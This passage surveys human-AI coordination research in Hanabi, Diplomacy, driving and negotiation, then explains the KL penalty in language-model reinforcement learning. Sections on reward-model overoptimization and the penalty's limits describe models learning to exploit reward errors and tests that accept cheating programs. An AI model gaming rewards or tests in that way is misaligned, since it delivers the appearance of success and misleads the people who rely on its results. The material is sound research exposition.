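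In Hanabi, the relabelings are the 120 ways to rearrange the five card colors. A convention that a hint of one particular color means "discard your first card" would fail, because the partner's colors would be different in the next game.

Hu and colleagues tested this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Agents trained with an existing self-play method scored 24.0 with copies of themselves but 2.5 with agents from other runs. Other-play raised the cross-run score to 15.3. Training agents to also predict which cards were playable raised that score to 17.7 without other-play and 22.1 with it.

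Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 (±1.23) with an other-play agent and 9.15 (±1.18) with a published self-play agent. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points instead of scoring zero, so these scores are not comparable with piKL3's. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in the random seed, so an agent can coordinate well with agents from other training runs and still do badly with people.

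Other-play also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are rearranged. When players have to make an arbitrary choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, an agent cannot infer from symmetry which option people chose. Diplomacy's map is irregular, so it has little symmetry for other-play to use.

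### Taking hints literally

In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues went further and trained agents not to read any convention into a partner's moves. Suppose that on the first turn of Hanabi a partner points out a player's green card. Only 1s are playable then, and three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the card has a 30% chance of being playable if we ignore the cards the player can see. If both players have agreed to point out only playable cards, the chance is 100%. A player who wrongly assumes that agreement and plays the card will lose a life 70% of the time.

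The method calculates each action's expected score, Q(a), as if a fixed policy π₀ had made all the moves so far and the new policy π₁ will make all the later ones. The new policy is then

π₁(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/T)

where T is a temperature. This is the piKL formula with a uniform anchor. If π₀ is random, a partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond its literal content. The agent can still learn to give useful hints, because it assumes that its partner will use the information sensibly from then on.

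Hu and colleagues proved that each combination of π₀ and T has exactly one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy, apart from approximation errors. The resulting agents averaged 20.92 points with each other without using conventions. Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ adds inferences gradually, starting with the assumption that a partner gives hints for a reason.

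The researchers tested these agents with an imitation network but not with people. According to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, methods without human data score about 16 with such a network, while agents trained on human games score about 23. That gap overstates the advantage with real people, because the agents trained on human games had practiced with this kind of network. For example, the unpenalized agent averaged 23.2 with its imitation partner but 16.7 with the 56 human testers.

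### Practicing with varied partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with a varied group. The method first trains several self-play agents separately and saves copies from different stages of training, so the group includes both unskilled and skilled partners. It then trains a new agent to work well with all of them.

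Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. People scored higher with the new agent, which had trained with varied artificial partners, than with agents from ordinary self-play or an agent trained alongside an imperfect imitation of human players. They also preferred the new agent as a partner.

Training with a population of partners works only if some of them behave enough like people. In Overcooked, much of the difficulty is staying out of the other cook's way, which an agent can practice with almost anyone. To learn a group's code, however, it needs a partner who uses that code. Lerer and Peysakhovich's landmark game had 6,840 possible codes, so if ten training partners each picked one at random, the chance that any of them used the group's code would be about 0.15%. Hu and colleagues (2020) also trained a population of agents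 in Hanabi, but agents from separate runs still coordinated poorly.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) discusses the newer alternative of training a single self-play agent across many generated environments. This has also improved coordination with unfamiliar partners.

People's preferences for AI partners do not always match the team's scores. Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with an other-play agent and with a bot that followed handwritten rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based bot.

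### Agreeing on a convention first

Human partners often discuss conventions before they play. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used written instructions to steer Hanabi agents toward strategies that people commonly use. People coordinated much better with the agents when they knew the agents' instructions. Because the person also adapts to the agent, the agent needs less information about human habits in advance.

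*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) notes that the usual tests with unfamiliar partners leave out such agreements. It still calls reliably following human-compatible conventions in Hanabi an open problem.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests what agents can achieve with a small amount of human data. It provides 3,079 human Hanabi games, about 1% of the number used for piKL3, and scores agents by how well they play with "human proxies" trained on a much larger collection. The paper describes a pressing need for methods that make better use of limited data, and it acknowledges that only games with people can fully validate the proxies.

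### Driving without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) is the best counterexample to the Diplomacy results. The Apple team trained a driving program on 1.6 billion simulated kilometers with no recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, fills each world with up to 150 road users controlled by one shared neural network. The program beat the best specialized programs on three benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it had caused only five that it could have avoided.

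Although Gigaflow uses no driving records, its designers supplied many human conventions in other ways:

| What human drivers share | What supplies it in Gigaflow |
|---|---|
| The side of the road | Lane directions on the map and a reward for following them |
| Stopping at red lights | A penalty for crossing the line |
| Smooth driving | A penalty for sharp changes in speed or direction |
| Allowing for other people's mistakes | Cars with varied and sometimes erratic behavior |

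The agents can tell from the map which side of the road to drive on. Some training maps were mirror images of others, so the agents presumably practiced on both sides. One of the benchmarks also includes places with left-hand traffic.

The cars behave differently because each has its own random weights on the parts of the reward, and no car can observe another's weights. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Up to 5% of cars sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. The researchers wanted a driver that stays safe without anyone else's cooperation, whereas DORA's copies could rely on each other.

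Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the reward as minimal, but Cornelisse and colleagues point out that it has nine separately tuned terms. The designers supplied knowledge of how people drive through their own choices instead of through recordings of human driving.

All the tests took place in simulation, with no people driving. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars followed a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. In Waymax they followed the paths of recorded drivers, but the formula controlled their speed. The AI driver's most striking result, an average of 3 million kilometers between incidents, comes from traffic consisting only of its own copies, with every car set to prioritize safety. That result is closer to DORA's results in games among DORAs than to a test with people.

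### A traffic rule that the reward left out

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller agents in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They gave no reward for yielding at the lines where a side road meets a main road. In 63 tests with one car approaching on each road, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the lines, the outcome changed in only one test.

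The copies had found a safe way to decide who goes first, but it differed from the traffic code. A person on the main road would expect priority, so a car that stops there could confuse them, and one that pulls out from a side road could endanger them.

Adding a penalty does not always solve the problem. The agents lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so they sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues also could not find a general rule for calculating whether a car had yielded, and they suggest learning such behavior from human data.

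The agents had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and did worse on the benchmarks, so larger models and longer training might fix some of the failures. But self-play gave them no incentive to follow the traffic code rather than conventions they had developed among themselves.

### When human data is needed

How much an agent needs human data depends on how much it loses when a partner responds unexpectedly, and on whether it has another way to learn how people respond.

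A car can usually slow down and wait, so a misunderstanding often causes only a delay. Maps and traffic laws also record many driving conventions. Human data therefore seems unnecessary for basic driving but helpful for customs that are hard to specify in a reward function. A small amount of data may be enough, because a driving policy can learn the rest in simulation.

Hanabi hints have a literal meaning, so agents can score about 21 with each other without conventions. Experts score 23.1 with each other, which suggests that shared conventions raise scores further, and this is why human data helps in Hanabi.

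A support order in Diplomacy is wasted if it doesn't match the order of the unit it supports, and no rulebook lists the habits players use to coordinate. Waiting is also risky because rivals who cooperate will keep gaining supply centers. DORA's average result shows that an agent can play adequately without human data, but the agents that did clearly better with people all used it.

In Diplomacy with conversation, human data is necessary for practical purposes, since neither symmetry nor varied training partners would teach an agent English.

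## The same penalty in language-model training

A language model learns to write from human text before reinforcement learning begins. Further training for reward can make its answers worse, so developers often add the same penalty that keeps Diplodocus close to human play. In language models, though, the penalty mainly guards against mistakes in the reward.

### The objective and its optimum

A language model is a policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y. Reinforcement learning with the penalty tries to maximize

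(average reward r(x, y)) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where the KL divergence is averaged over prompts. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct. The reference model π_ref stays fixed and is usually a copy of the model from just before this training.

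Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the policy that maximizes this objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one.

Suppose an answer earns 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, and the reference model passes with probability s. The optimal policy then passes with probability

s × exp(1/β) / (s × exp(1/β) + 1 − s)

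At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,026. A success rate of 1% therefore becomes 220.26/(220.26 + 0.99), or about 99.6%.

| Reference model succeeds | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 2.7% | 99.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The optimum only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. In practice, language models give almost every text some probability, but it can be too small to matter. If a solution needs ten unusual steps and the reference model takes each with probability 1/1,000, the solution has probability 10⁻³⁰. At the optimum, it is at least as likely as all the failures combined only if β is below about 0.014.

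The penalty also preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for answers that earn the same reward. Suppose a faulty test accepts both correct programs and programs that cheat, and the reference model writes correct ones 9% of the time and cheating ones 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes about 90% correct programs and 10% cheating ones. A different β changes how often the model passes the test, but 90% of the passing programs are still correct.

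*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where this property did harm. Training had been reducing the share of cheating answers below the original model's level. Raising β to 0.3 restored the original share, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

In Diplomacy, the same property is one of the method's main attractions. If two ways of dividing an attack are equally good, the agent can use how often people choose each one to predict what a partner is likely to do. For a language model, the reference model's mix of equally rewarded answers is worth keeping only if the mix itself is good.

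### Side by side with piKL

Each term in the language-model objective has a counterpart in piKL:

| | piKL in Diplomacy | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Human imitation policy, τ(a) | Reference model, π_ref(y\|x) |
| What the policy chooses | One turn's orders, a | A whole answer, y |
| What it tries to increase | Expected game score, Q(a) | Reward, r(x, y) |
| Weight of the penalty | λ | β |
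| Optimum | τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z | π_ref(y\|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) |

Both penalties use the divergence in the same direction, which language-model researchers call the reverse KL.

Equal values of λ and β can have very different effects because rewards differ in size. A good Diplomacy order might raise the expected score by 0.05, which at λ = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 1.65. A correct answer in the pass-or-fail example raises the reward by 1, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 22,026. A value of 0.1 therefore keeps a Diplomacy agent close to human habits but lets a language model change a great deal. Reward models also differ in scale, so a β from one project may mean little in another.

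The Diplomacy researchers did not present their method as a version of language-model training. In their discussion of related work, Jacob and colleagues compared the penalty with methods from robotics and with AlphaStar, and Bakhtin and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022. Neither discussion mentions the penalty in language models, so the parallel rests on the matching formulas.

### Negotiators that drifted from English

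An earlier project at Facebook AI Research ran into the same problem as in Diplomacy while training a language model. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to negotiate in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both scored zero if they could not agree.

The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. Its English was fluent, but it gave in too easily. They then had copies of the network negotiate with each other and used reinforcement learning to raise their scores. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, because the reward depended on the deals they reached and not on whether they used English.

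Lewis and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They froze one of the negotiators as a copy of the imitation network, so that the learning bot always had a partner that used human language. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, they made one imitation update on the human dialogues. The method had no explicit KL penalty, but the imitation updates likewise kept the bot near human behavior. Lerer and Peysakhovich later combined self-play and imitation in a similar way.

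The bots kept to understandable English, but they negotiated better with some partners than with others. The table gives the bot's average score followed by its partner's. The version with planning also simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing each message.

| Bot | With the imitation bot | With people | Share of talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
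| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the negotiation bot's score against its practice partner, an imitation network, from 5.4 to 7.1, but its score with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The trained bots tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the imitation network, but people often walked away with nothing instead of giving in. Staying close to human language did not teach the bots how a person would react to a stubborn offer. BRBot, the Diplomacy agent trained against fixed imitation policies, had a similar weakness.

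### From a penalty to a Bayesian update

In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Jaques and colleagues used an explicit KL penalty to keep sequence-generating networks near their original behavior during fine-tuning. Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to fine-tuning pretrained language models in 2019. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization in training from human feedback as of 2026.

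Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the method differently in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. The optimum π* has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the pass-or-fail example, β = 0.1 makes the evidence for a correct answer 22,026 times stronger than for a wrong one. That makes a correct answer likely if its prior probability is 1%, but not if it is one in a million.

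In this interpretation, the aim of training is a specific distribution of answers, whereas reward alone would be highest if the model always gave its best-scoring answer. piKL can be read the same way, with human habits as the prior and the expected score as the evidence. In Diplomacy, however, the evidence depends on what six other players will do.

### When the reward is wrong

Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained to score highly can learn to exploit those mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the KL penalty. Lambert's examples of what can go wrong include repeated text, unexpected switches to another language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely incorrect.

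Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against a small model's score while tracking the gold score.

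The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept improving. Gao and colleagues related the gold score R to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results, and b is unrelated to the penalty weight β. The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). For a simpler method that samples n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, they found R(d) = d × (a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose this second formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

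Reward models with more parameters or more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

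*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) found that in clinical counseling and creative writing, language models trained only on a reward model's score kept scoring higher, but their results on external benchmarks eventually declined. The paper's remedy is more targeted than a KL penalty. During training, a second language model looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes a specific penalty for each. This allowed longer training and gave better final results.

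The KL penalty also did little to reduce reward hacking in a newer test. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge and tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight and without a penalty.

The formula for π* shows how the penalty can fail. Suppose ordinary good answers score 1, but the reward model mistakenly gives a 3 to a meaningless answer that the reference model writes once in a million times. At β = 0.1, the extra 2 points multiply that answer's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, which is more than enough to offset its rarity. The penalty works well against small errors in the reward, but a large enough error can overcome it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* makes the same point in its subtitle about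 "heavy-tailed" errors, in which extreme mistakes are more common than under a bell curve.

### How far a model can safely move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model should move from its reference, given the amount of preference data behind its reward model. In their simplified setting, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain in quality is at most

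σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 8.7, so increasing the KL divergence beyond 8.7 cannot raise the limit any further. It only gives the model more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise the logarithm to 9.4, which would increase the largest possible gain by only about 4%.

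The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula fitted the results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. This gives a practical reason to limit the KL divergence, because the data can only support a certain amount of optimization.

A Diplomacy agent's final reward comes from a fixed rule that converts supply centers into a score, so the agent cannot earn points for a position that merely looks good to a judge. Its value network's estimates can still be wrong, especially for games with people.

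### Two curves that rise and then fall

The frozen variant of HumanDNVI, which chose from human-like candidates during self-play, produced a curve much like Gao and colleagues'. In their 2021 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues also tested an agent that used search with networks trained only on human games. It scored 13.9% against six SearchBots, roughly the frozen variant's starting score. Early self-play raised the frozen variant's score to 36.3%, but it later fell to 28.4%.

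| | Gao and colleagues' language models | The frozen Diplomacy agent |
|---|---|---|
| What training improves | Score from a small reward model | Results against copies of itself |
| What the researchers want | Score from the gold model | Results against other players |
| Why the two differ | The small reward model makes mistakes | Other players behave differently from the copies |
| How the researchers tracked progress | KL divergence from the original model | Number of training updates |

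In both cases, the early gains carry over to the researchers' actual goal, because imitation leaves obvious room for improvement. Avoiding a blunder, for example, helps against almost anyone. Later in training, more of the gains depend on the small reward model's errors or on how the agent's copies happen to play.

The Diplomacy curve is much less certain. It has only three measurements after the start, and its shape depends on the opponents. Against six DipNets, search with the original human-trained networks scored 48.1%, more than the frozen variant scored at any of those three measurements. There was therefore no early gain, perhaps because search alone could already exploit such weak opponents.

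The two problems also need different solutions. A more accurate reward model would help Gao and colleagues' language models, but an agent that already receives the correct game score needs more realistic partners.

The penalty may have worked better in Diplomacy because, during Diplodocus's training, it also kept the other six players closer to human play, which changed the scores the agent learned from. Diplodocus-High kept improving without drifting away from human play. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty slowed the language model's movement along the same curve and left the reward model's mistakes unchanged.

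### Where the parallel breaks

Diplodocus learns while its simulated opponents are also learning. In language-model training, the model is usually the only learner, and the reward for an answer does not depend on what other copies of the model write. For a fixed reward, reference model and β, the penalized objective has exactly one optimum. In Diplomacy, each player's best policy depends on the others' policies, so there may be several stable outcomes even with the penalty.

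Diplomacy's fixed anchor policy predicts what people will do, which helps the agent cooperate with them. A language model's reference policy is also fixed, but it has usually already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues, for example, started from models fine-tuned on human demonstrations of good answers, and Lambert notes that the reference can even be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Staying close to the reference therefore preserves the behavior of an AI assistant, which may differ considerably from how people write.

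Preserving that behavior can still help a model keep its earlier skills. Lambert discusses a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that models forgot more the further they moved from the original model. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for about 96% of the variation in forgetting. A Diplomacy agent most needs to preserve its knowledge of how people play.

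The programs also search for good choices differently. During a game, Diplodocus considers up to 30 complete sets of orders for each player and can compare their estimated scores directly. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so it is trained on only the few it writes and may never reach the optimum in the formula.

If the model writes five answers to each prompt and succeeds 1% of the time, about one prompt in 20 produces at least one success to learn from. At a success rate of one in a million, only about one prompt in 200,000 does. Lowering β makes a rare success more valuable but does not make the first one easier to find. Diplomacy's candidate list creates a similar obstacle, which DORA's double-oracle step was designed to overcome.

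Diplodocus uses one set of λ values to predict other players and a much lower λ to choose its own orders. The standard language-model objective has a single β and no separate model of how anyone will respond. A reward model predicts which answer a person would prefer, not what that person would say or do next. This matters little when the model answers a single math question, but it could matter much more in a negotiation. Lewis and colleagues' negotiation bots learned demands that worked on an imitation network but drove people away.

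### Estimating the penalty

Diplodocus can compute its penalty exactly, because it has the human probability of every candidate on its list. Computing the exact KL divergence for a language model would require summing over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the answers the model writes during training.

The simplest estimate, called K1, adds up

ln(π(token)/π_ref(token))

for every token, or piece of text, in an answer. A popular alternative, K3, uses the opposite ratio, q = π_ref(token)/π(token), and adds up

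q − 1 − ln q

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the reference model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second. K3 is 0.193 for the first and 0.095 for the second. Both average 0.144, the true KL divergence, but K3 varies much less and is never negative.

Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the average K1 is 0.01 per token, the total for a 500-token answer is 5. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer in the earlier example.

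An estimate of the penalty can be right on average and still change the model in the wrong way. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two ways to use the estimate. Developers can subtract it from the reward, which teaches the model to avoid answers with a high penalty. They can also add it to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and have the software calculate directly how each parameter affects the estimate. GRPO, a widely used method that compares several answers to the same question, adds the K3 estimate to the loss.

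| Estimate and position | Matches the intended penalty on average? | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable, with the best results |
| K1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable, but with worse results |

Putting K1 in the loss cancels the penalty. The calculation pushes down the probability of each answer the model writes, but the probabilities of all answers must still add up to one, so the pushes average out to zero and leave only random noise. Developers may not realize that they are effectively training without a penalty.

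Using the K3 estimator in the loss keeps the model close to its reference, but it acts more like a per-token penalty on KL(π_ref‖π). Cornelisse and Vinitsky used this direction of KL for their driving agents. It mainly penalizes a model for dropping behavior that is common in the reference.

The researchers tested these versions by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems. At β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by an average of 6% on math tests and 19% on science questions, relative to its scores with K3. The same comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave relative gains of 16% and 4%. Both models are fairly small, so these results cannot show how much the choice matters for the largest models.

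*A Comedy of Estimators* reports that incorrect versions of the penalty had spread to widely used training software, so two experiments with the same β may have applied quite different penalties. This complicates any comparison between models trained with the penalty and models trained without it. The second group includes some recent models, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

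## What happens when the language-model penalty is weakened or removed

From 2025 on, many developers reduced or dropped the KL penalty when training language models on verifiable rewards, such as a correct final answer or a passed test. An automatic check is harder to exploit than a reward model, so they had less need for protection against a faulty reward. They also hoped a less constrained model would reason in ways its starting version rarely would.

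### Why developers removed it

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues briefly for removing the penalty. Developers who train a model on human preferences want to adjust its behavior while keeping it close to the original model. A model that learns to reason through long chains of steps will move far from the original anyway, so DAPO's developers considered the penalty unnecessary. They also used no reward model. An answer earned 1 if it matched the known result and −1 otherwise.

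DAPO, which removes the penalty, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B from almost 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%. In the published comparison, five other changes, added one at a time, account for the 20-point difference. The comparison has no entry for removing the penalty, so it does not show whether that helped.

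*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long answers, followed DAPO in leaving out the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, left it out because the model and its reference copy did not both fit in the memory of the team's two GPUs.

DAPO still limits how much the model changes in response to each batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion since the model wrote the batch, the training program stops pushing it higher. At the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012. DAPO raises the limit to 28% to give rare tokens more room to rise. But each new batch starts from the latest model, so the increases compound, and the limit slows the total change without capping it. Even at 20% per batch, the token's probability could pass 0.5 after 22 batches.

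### A weak penalty with a moving reference

DeepSeek kept the penalty for its reasoning models but made it very weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and R1, which also learned from examples of readable reasoning. Both used a penalty weight of 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

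DeepSeek says that a model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration with stability. NVIDIA's ProRL, another 2025 recipe, also keeps a penalty and periodically resets the reference model.

At a weight of 0.001, the penalty hardly restricts what the model could eventually learn. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy under the penalty favors correct answers unless the reference model's chance of writing one is below exp(−1,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A model would never produce such an answer in training, with or without a penalty. The calculation is a rough guide because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

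Replacing the reference model loosens the penalty further, because the penalty then excludes any distance the model moved before the last replacement. Diplodocus used a fixed reference model to avoid this.

These recipes do not show what the leading companies do with their strongest models. The DAPO paper complains that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 both left out key training details.

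### More correct answers, fewer different ones

A common test of whether training adds new abilities is Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes the model more consistent at problems it could already solve, its first attempts improve but its Pass@k for large k does not.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare training with and without a penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, which matches the training task, and on Spider, which covers other databases. They also tested the trained models on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

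| Training | Bird, first attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, first attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref) | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
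| Li and colleagues' method, KL(π_ref‖π) | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

After every kind of training, the model did much better on its first attempt at Bird but was less likely to succeed at least once in 16 attempts. This can happen when training makes common solutions more reliable and rare ones rarer. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training cuts the 10% to 1%, that chance falls to 15%.

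The usual penalty preserved some of the variety that would otherwise have been lost on Bird. Compared with GRPO without a penalty, it did no better on Spider and worse in mathematics. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the penalty again lowered Llama's average Pass@k, from 51.8% to 49.6%, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Li and colleagues also counted how many problems a trained model solved among those the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. On Bird, DAPO solved more of these than GRPO did. But the starting model could also solve some of them with more attempts. It solved 68.8% of Bird's problems within eight attempts and 75.0% within 16, so with eight more attempts it solved about a fifth of the problems it had failed. A trained model has to solve a larger share than that before its new solutions are evidence of a new ability.

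In their own method, Li and colleagues reversed the direction of the penalty, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky did for driving, to keep the model from dropping common solutions. They applied it only to easier problems, which the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts. Because they made both changes together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

A related version, which uses a symmetric measure of divergence, shows that covering more problems can come with lower first-attempt success. On Bird, its success within 16 attempts rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model's 75.0%, but its first-attempt success fell from 62.8% to 57.4%, below that of GRPO without a penalty.

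### Why the penalized objective can favor few answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argued in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself can cause a loss of variety, even if training works perfectly. The optimum weights each answer by exp(r/β), so small differences in reward have very large effects when β is small. At β = 0.001, an answer that earns 0.99 is downweighted by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to one that earns 1.

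Correct answers usually earn the same reward under an automatic check, and the optimal policy then produces them in the same proportions relative to one another as the reference model does. A correct approach that the reference model rarely takes therefore stays rare compared with the common one, whatever the value of β.

"Collapse" is a strong word when rewards are equal, because the optimum is exactly as varied among correct answers as the reference model. It is narrow only if the reference model already favored one approach, and removing the penalty does not fix that. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward alone cannot distinguish between policies that always succeed, including one that gives the same answer every time. A small penalty selects one of these policies, approximately the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

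Training without a penalty tends to favor whatever is already common. Suppose a model writes one correct solution 9% of the time and another 1% of the time. In a group of 16 answers, the rarer solution is missing 85% of the time, and training cannot reinforce it when it is missing. The common solution is reinforced more often, so it becomes even more common relative to the rare one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to maximizing average reward, an effect that a KL penalty can only counteract. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that rare successes receive more reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise argues that penalizing a model for diverging from the reference model does not stop it from settling on one high-scoring solution.

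*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this by proving that the penalized optimum cannot collapse, because every answer keeps some probability. Both claims can be true, since an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is possible but will never appear in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but rare answers until they are as likely as common ones. If one correct answer is one-ninth as likely as another and β is 0.1, the rarer one needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. The researchers report that the bonus increased variety in language and chemistry models without lowering quality.

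Such a bonus would be a bad idea for many Diplomacy orders. Unlike a correct proof, a support order may be less valuable when it is rare, because the other player is less likely to make the matching move.

### What the penalty does for stability

Long training runs can also fail, with accuracy dropping suddenly after steady gains. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports this with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. It also happened when a KL penalty was added to GRPO.

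The penalty made little difference to scores either. When trained with GRPO, each of the two main models tested got the same scores on the 2025 and 2026 AIME with the penalty as without it, and its scores on two other benchmarks differed by at most 3.4 percentage points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these comparisons could easily miss a modest effect.

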